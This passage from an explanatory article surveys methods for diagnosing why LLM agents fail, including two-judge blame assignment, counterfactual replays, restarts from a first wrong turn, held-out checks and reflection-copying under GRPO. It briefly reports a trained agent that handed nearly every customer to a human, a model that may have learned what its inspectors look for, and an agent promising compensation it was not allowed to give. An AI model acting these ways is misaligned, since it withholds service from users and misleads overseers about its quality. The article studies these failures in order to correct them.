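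Each judge may abstain and can name only a skill that the team used. The failure counts against a skill only if both judges name that skill at the same level of the team's work (the overall plan, one stage of the collaboration, or one agent's role) and their average confidence is high enough. Otherwise the program records the cause as unresolved and leaves every skill's record unchanged. Tian and colleagues describe this as a conservative rule for accepting evidence, not as proof of cause.

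Suppose the team used four skills and one of them caused the failure. Each of two judges picks the right skill half the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. If their mistakes are independent, the judges agree on the right skill in 25% of failures and on the same wrong skill in about 8%. When they agree, they are therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for one judge alone. They disagree on the remaining two thirds of failures, which stay unresolved.

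The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If both tend to blame the last skill before a visible error, they will often agree on the wrong cause. Two copies of the same model given the same log are unlikely to be fully independent.

Accepted blame matters because AECG keeps two estimates of each skill's reliability, a long-term one and a recent one that gives less weight to old results. Suppose a skill contributes to eight successes and then to two failures that both judges attribute to it. If each new result halves the weight of the earlier ones, the recent estimate falls to 0.37 while the long-term estimate is still 0.75. (Both start from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and the example treats every result as certain.) A gap like this can put the skill up for review. If the judges had disagreed about both failures, the recent estimate would have stayed at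 0.75, so a skill that has stopped working could remain in use.

AECG assigns credit much less selectively than blame, since it counts a success in favour of every skill the team used. Even a skill that slowed the team down gets credit if the team recovers. This resembles the false-success error that Zhao and colleagues' annotators found in agents' lessons.

AECG scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of three team designs and four benchmarks, beating the best competing memory method by up to 10.2 points. Accuracy fell by up to 16.9 points when Tian and colleagues stopped keeping each skill at the level its evidence came from. This supports limiting where a lesson applies, but it doesn't show whether two judges assign blame better than one.

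### Replaying with one thing changed

An experiment can test a diagnosis more directly than another opinion can, because it follows the counterfactual definition of a cause. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) uses replays for this purpose with customer-service agents at a food-delivery company. A failed conversation may result from the model, its written instructions, or a faulty tool. Retraining the model makes sense only in the first case, because in the others it would learn to work around faults in the instructions or tool.

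Their system first checks that a failure happened. An outside frontier model inspects the conversation, and a separate reviewer challenges its conclusion. Neither sees which model wrote the replies or what earlier checks concluded, so they can't repeat a previous verdict. The reviewer can also decide that the agent's behaviour was correct or that the evidence is inconclusive.

When a failure is confirmed, the system replays the case if possible, changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. Suppose an agent promises compensation that the company doesn't allow. If another model makes the same promise with the same instructions, the instructions are a likely cause. If the original model stops making the promise when the instructions are corrected, the evidence that the original instructions caused the failure is stronger. The system can record several causes if the replays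 point to more than one, or label the cause "unknown" if they point to none.

The "unknown" label could prevent errors that an ordinary reflection prompt encourages, such as the imaginary failures in Yu and colleagues' experiment, because it gives the agent an alternative to making up a cause. However, the agent could also overuse the label and learn very little.

These replays identify which component failed, but not at which step. To find the step, Jiang and colleagues look for the first decision that was unacceptable given what the agent could see and the company rules in force at the time. If that first error came from a tool, they repair the tool and don't train the model on its later mistakes, because the model was working from bad information.

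If the first error was the model's, another model proposes the smallest correction. The correction can't use facts that emerged later. In one example, a tool reported only that an order was "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The correction may remove that unsupported claim but not replace it with an order status the agent learned afterwards. Agents writing reflections could use the same rule, since advice that depends on hindsight may be impossible to follow next time.

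An independent verifier then approves or rejects the correction. Jiang and colleagues note that approval doesn't mean the conversation would have ended well. They test whether the original model repeats its error from the same starting point, but don't run the conversation to its end from the corrected reply.

Over five rounds of training, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. GPT-5.4, the larger commercial model that the company wanted to replace, had a rate of 4.60%. The same kind of inspection selected the training failures and produced these scores, so the model may partly have learned what the inspectors look for. User satisfaction, a more independent measure, rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above. These results are for the whole system and don't show how much the replays contributed.

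CARE also shows that a good diagnosis does not guarantee successful training. Jiang and colleagues trained the model on a small set of verified corrections in three ways. When they trained it to imitate the corrections, training collapsed. When they trained it to prefer each correction to the original error, it began handing customers to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. In the third method, the model wrote its own replies while a copy of it that had seen the diagnosis and the correction guided its choice of words. The model trained this way passed 94.1% of cases.

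### Restarting from the first wrong turn

*Agent-Reflex* tests suspected errors by restarting episodes and measures how much the restarts contribute. Nine models with 4 to 284 billion parameters worked on the same tasks in 557 simulated software environments, which sometimes returned errors, as real tools do. An analysis model and a program that checks the result sorted the attempts into successes and failures and marked the first wrong turn in each failure.

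The analysis model then compared successes and failures on the same task and wrote rules that link a bad pattern to a way of recovering from it. Such a comparison can rule out some false diagnoses. In the mug task, it would have ruled out the search order as the cause, because the order was the same in the failed and successful attempts. But a single pair of attempts usually differs in many ways, so it can't identify the cause by itself.

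The method next creates training examples from the failures:

- It restores the environment to its state just before the first wrong turn, gives the agent the matching rule and lets it continue.
- It restarts the whole task with the rule, in case the original plan was wrong.
- It keeps the wrong turn and adds a correction from a simulated user.

The program keeps only attempts that end in success. For both kinds of restart, it also removes the rule from the saved example so the agent learns to recover without being told how.

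A successful restart doesn't prove that the rule identified the cause, since Canale and Soulis's random restarts worked 27.7% of the time without any advice. If a rule raised that rate to 50%, more than half of the saved recoveries would have happened anyway. The saved recoveries may still be good training examples, but they are weak evidence for the diagnosis. Restarting the same number of times without the rule would show how often the agent recovers without it.

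The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without each kind of example. They tested it on two sets of service tasks with unreliable tools and users:

| Training examples | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 45.9% | 12.3% |
| No restarts from the first wrong turn | 41.3% | 8.9% |
| No restarts from the beginning | 42.4% | 10.2% |
| No user corrections | 43.0% | 10.9% |

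Restarting from the first wrong turn helped most, by 4.6 and 3.4 points. This is the closest result here to a measured gain from replaying a suspect step. But dropping any of the three kinds also leaves the model with fewer examples, and the differences between the kinds are small. Restarting from randomly chosen steps instead would test whether the location mattered.

Tian and colleagues use replays to test the lesson instead of the step. A revised skill goes back into use only if it fixes every selected case where the old version failed and does about as well on cases where the old version succeeded. Some revisions leave the procedure unchanged and only narrow the situations in which it applies.

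The second requirement would catch many lessons that apply too widely, such as the "Back to Search" rule from Zhao and colleagues' study. A shopping agent that clicked that button on every results page would fail on tasks that used to end in a purchase.

### Judging a reflection by what happens next

Another approach keeps a diagnosis if it improves later results, regardless of how it looks. *NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents made of several modules, such as one that searches for documents and one that writes the answer. When the final answer is wrong, a language model works backwards through the modules that contributed to it and suggests a correction for each one it labels as responsible.

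Liu and colleagues then count how many separate failures led to the same correction. If 12 of 100 attempts support a correction and the model's confidence in it is 0.8, the correction's score is 0.12 × 0.8, or about 0.10. Recurring corrections rank higher. This reduces the influence of one unlucky episode, but it wouldn't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

The method adopts the new instructions only if they improve results on held-out tasks without making results too much worse elsewhere. On three benchmarks, the resulting agent averaged 59.0% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 51.1% for GEPA, a strong prompt-rewriting method. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it averaged 63.3%, compared with 59.4% for a version of GEPA.

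The held-out test applies to the updated memory as a whole, so a false instruction can pass alongside several useful ones. SkillOpt has a similar test, and Zhao and colleagues' annotators still found misattribution in 31% to 49% of its updates. SkillOpt may have later rejected some of those updates.

Researchers can also use later results to train the model that writes the reflections. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate model to write reflections for an agent whose own weights stayed fixed. The reward for a reflection was the score on the next attempt minus the score on the attempt it explained. A reflection on a failed attempt therefore received a reward if the next attempt succeeded and nothing if it failed again.

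This reward is noisy. In the invented coffee machine example, the correct lesson would go unrewarded 45% of the time, while a useless one would be rewarded 30% of the time. Over thousands of attempts, the difference should still be clear.

But the reward measures whether a reflection is useful, not whether its diagnosis is accurate. The reflection from the mug episode would have earned the full reward despite its wrong diagnosis, because the next attempt succeeded. Rewarding success on retries of the same task also favours facts about that task, which Zhao and colleagues found hard to use elsewhere.

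Training can make reflections more repetitive. *Escaping the Echo Trap* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reflect on a problem several times in a row. The models tended to repeat earlier reflections because this kept earning rewards, and as training reinforced the copying, they stopped trying new strategies.

Du and colleagues attribute this to imprecise credit assignment in GRPO. Suppose a model's first reflection corrects a mistake, the next two copy it, and the final answer is right. GRPO makes a credit assignment error of its own by rewarding all three reflections equally, which teaches the model to copy earlier reflections.

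Du and colleagues try to reduce the copying of reflections by training with a tree-structured version of GRPO. Several possible reflections can branch off from the same point, so training can compare their results directly. In a hypothetical case where a copied reflection leads to success in three of eight continuations and a new one in five of eight, the new one should get more credit. They report that the method reduced the copying and improved results on several benchmarks.

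The frozen memories in Dixit and colleagues' logs can't have come from this kind of training, because the Reflexion loop doesn't reward the model for its reflections. The Echo Trap is a separate cause of the same symptom.

### What the checks cost

Matching a quotation to a log takes almost no compute, but producing the diagnosis takes more. FAULT's ALFWorld run involved 20,480 episodes with three diagnoses each, about 61,000 diagnoses in total. Agent-Reflex needed more episodes than FAULT before its restarts began. One attempt by each of the nine models at 60 tasks in each of 557 environments comes to about 300,000 episodes.

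| Test of the diagnosis | Main extra cost | Best evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation is genuine (*My FAULT*) | Three diagnoses per episode | The whole method gained 10.4 points on ALFWorld and lost 2.7 on search questions, compared with GiGPO |
| Two judges agree (Tian and colleagues) | Two judgments per failure | The whole system led in 11 of 12 comparisons |
| Replays isolate a component (Jiang and colleagues) | Reruns, outside reviewers and human repairs | Confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97% with the whole system |
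| A restart succeeds (*Agent-Reflex*) | Saved environment states and many new episodes | Removing restarts from the first wrong turn cost 3.4 to 4.6 points |
| Held-out results improve (Liu and colleagues) | Extra tasks, run with the old and new memory | The whole method gained 3.9 to 7.9 points over GEPA |
| Training compares reflections (Du and colleagues) | Several continuations from the same point | Less copying and better results on several benchmarks |

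The gains in the last column aren't comparable, because the models, tasks and baselines all differ. Only the Agent-Reflex figure comes from removing the test, and the amount of training data changed there too.

Between a failed attempt and the next, an agent can check the quotations in its reflection and ask for a second opinion. It can replay a suspect step only if the environment can be reset to its state before that step. This is easy in a simulated kitchen but impossible when a customer has already received the wrong answer. In that case, the best available substitute is a log or a simulation, and the result is only as reliable as the substitute is accurate.
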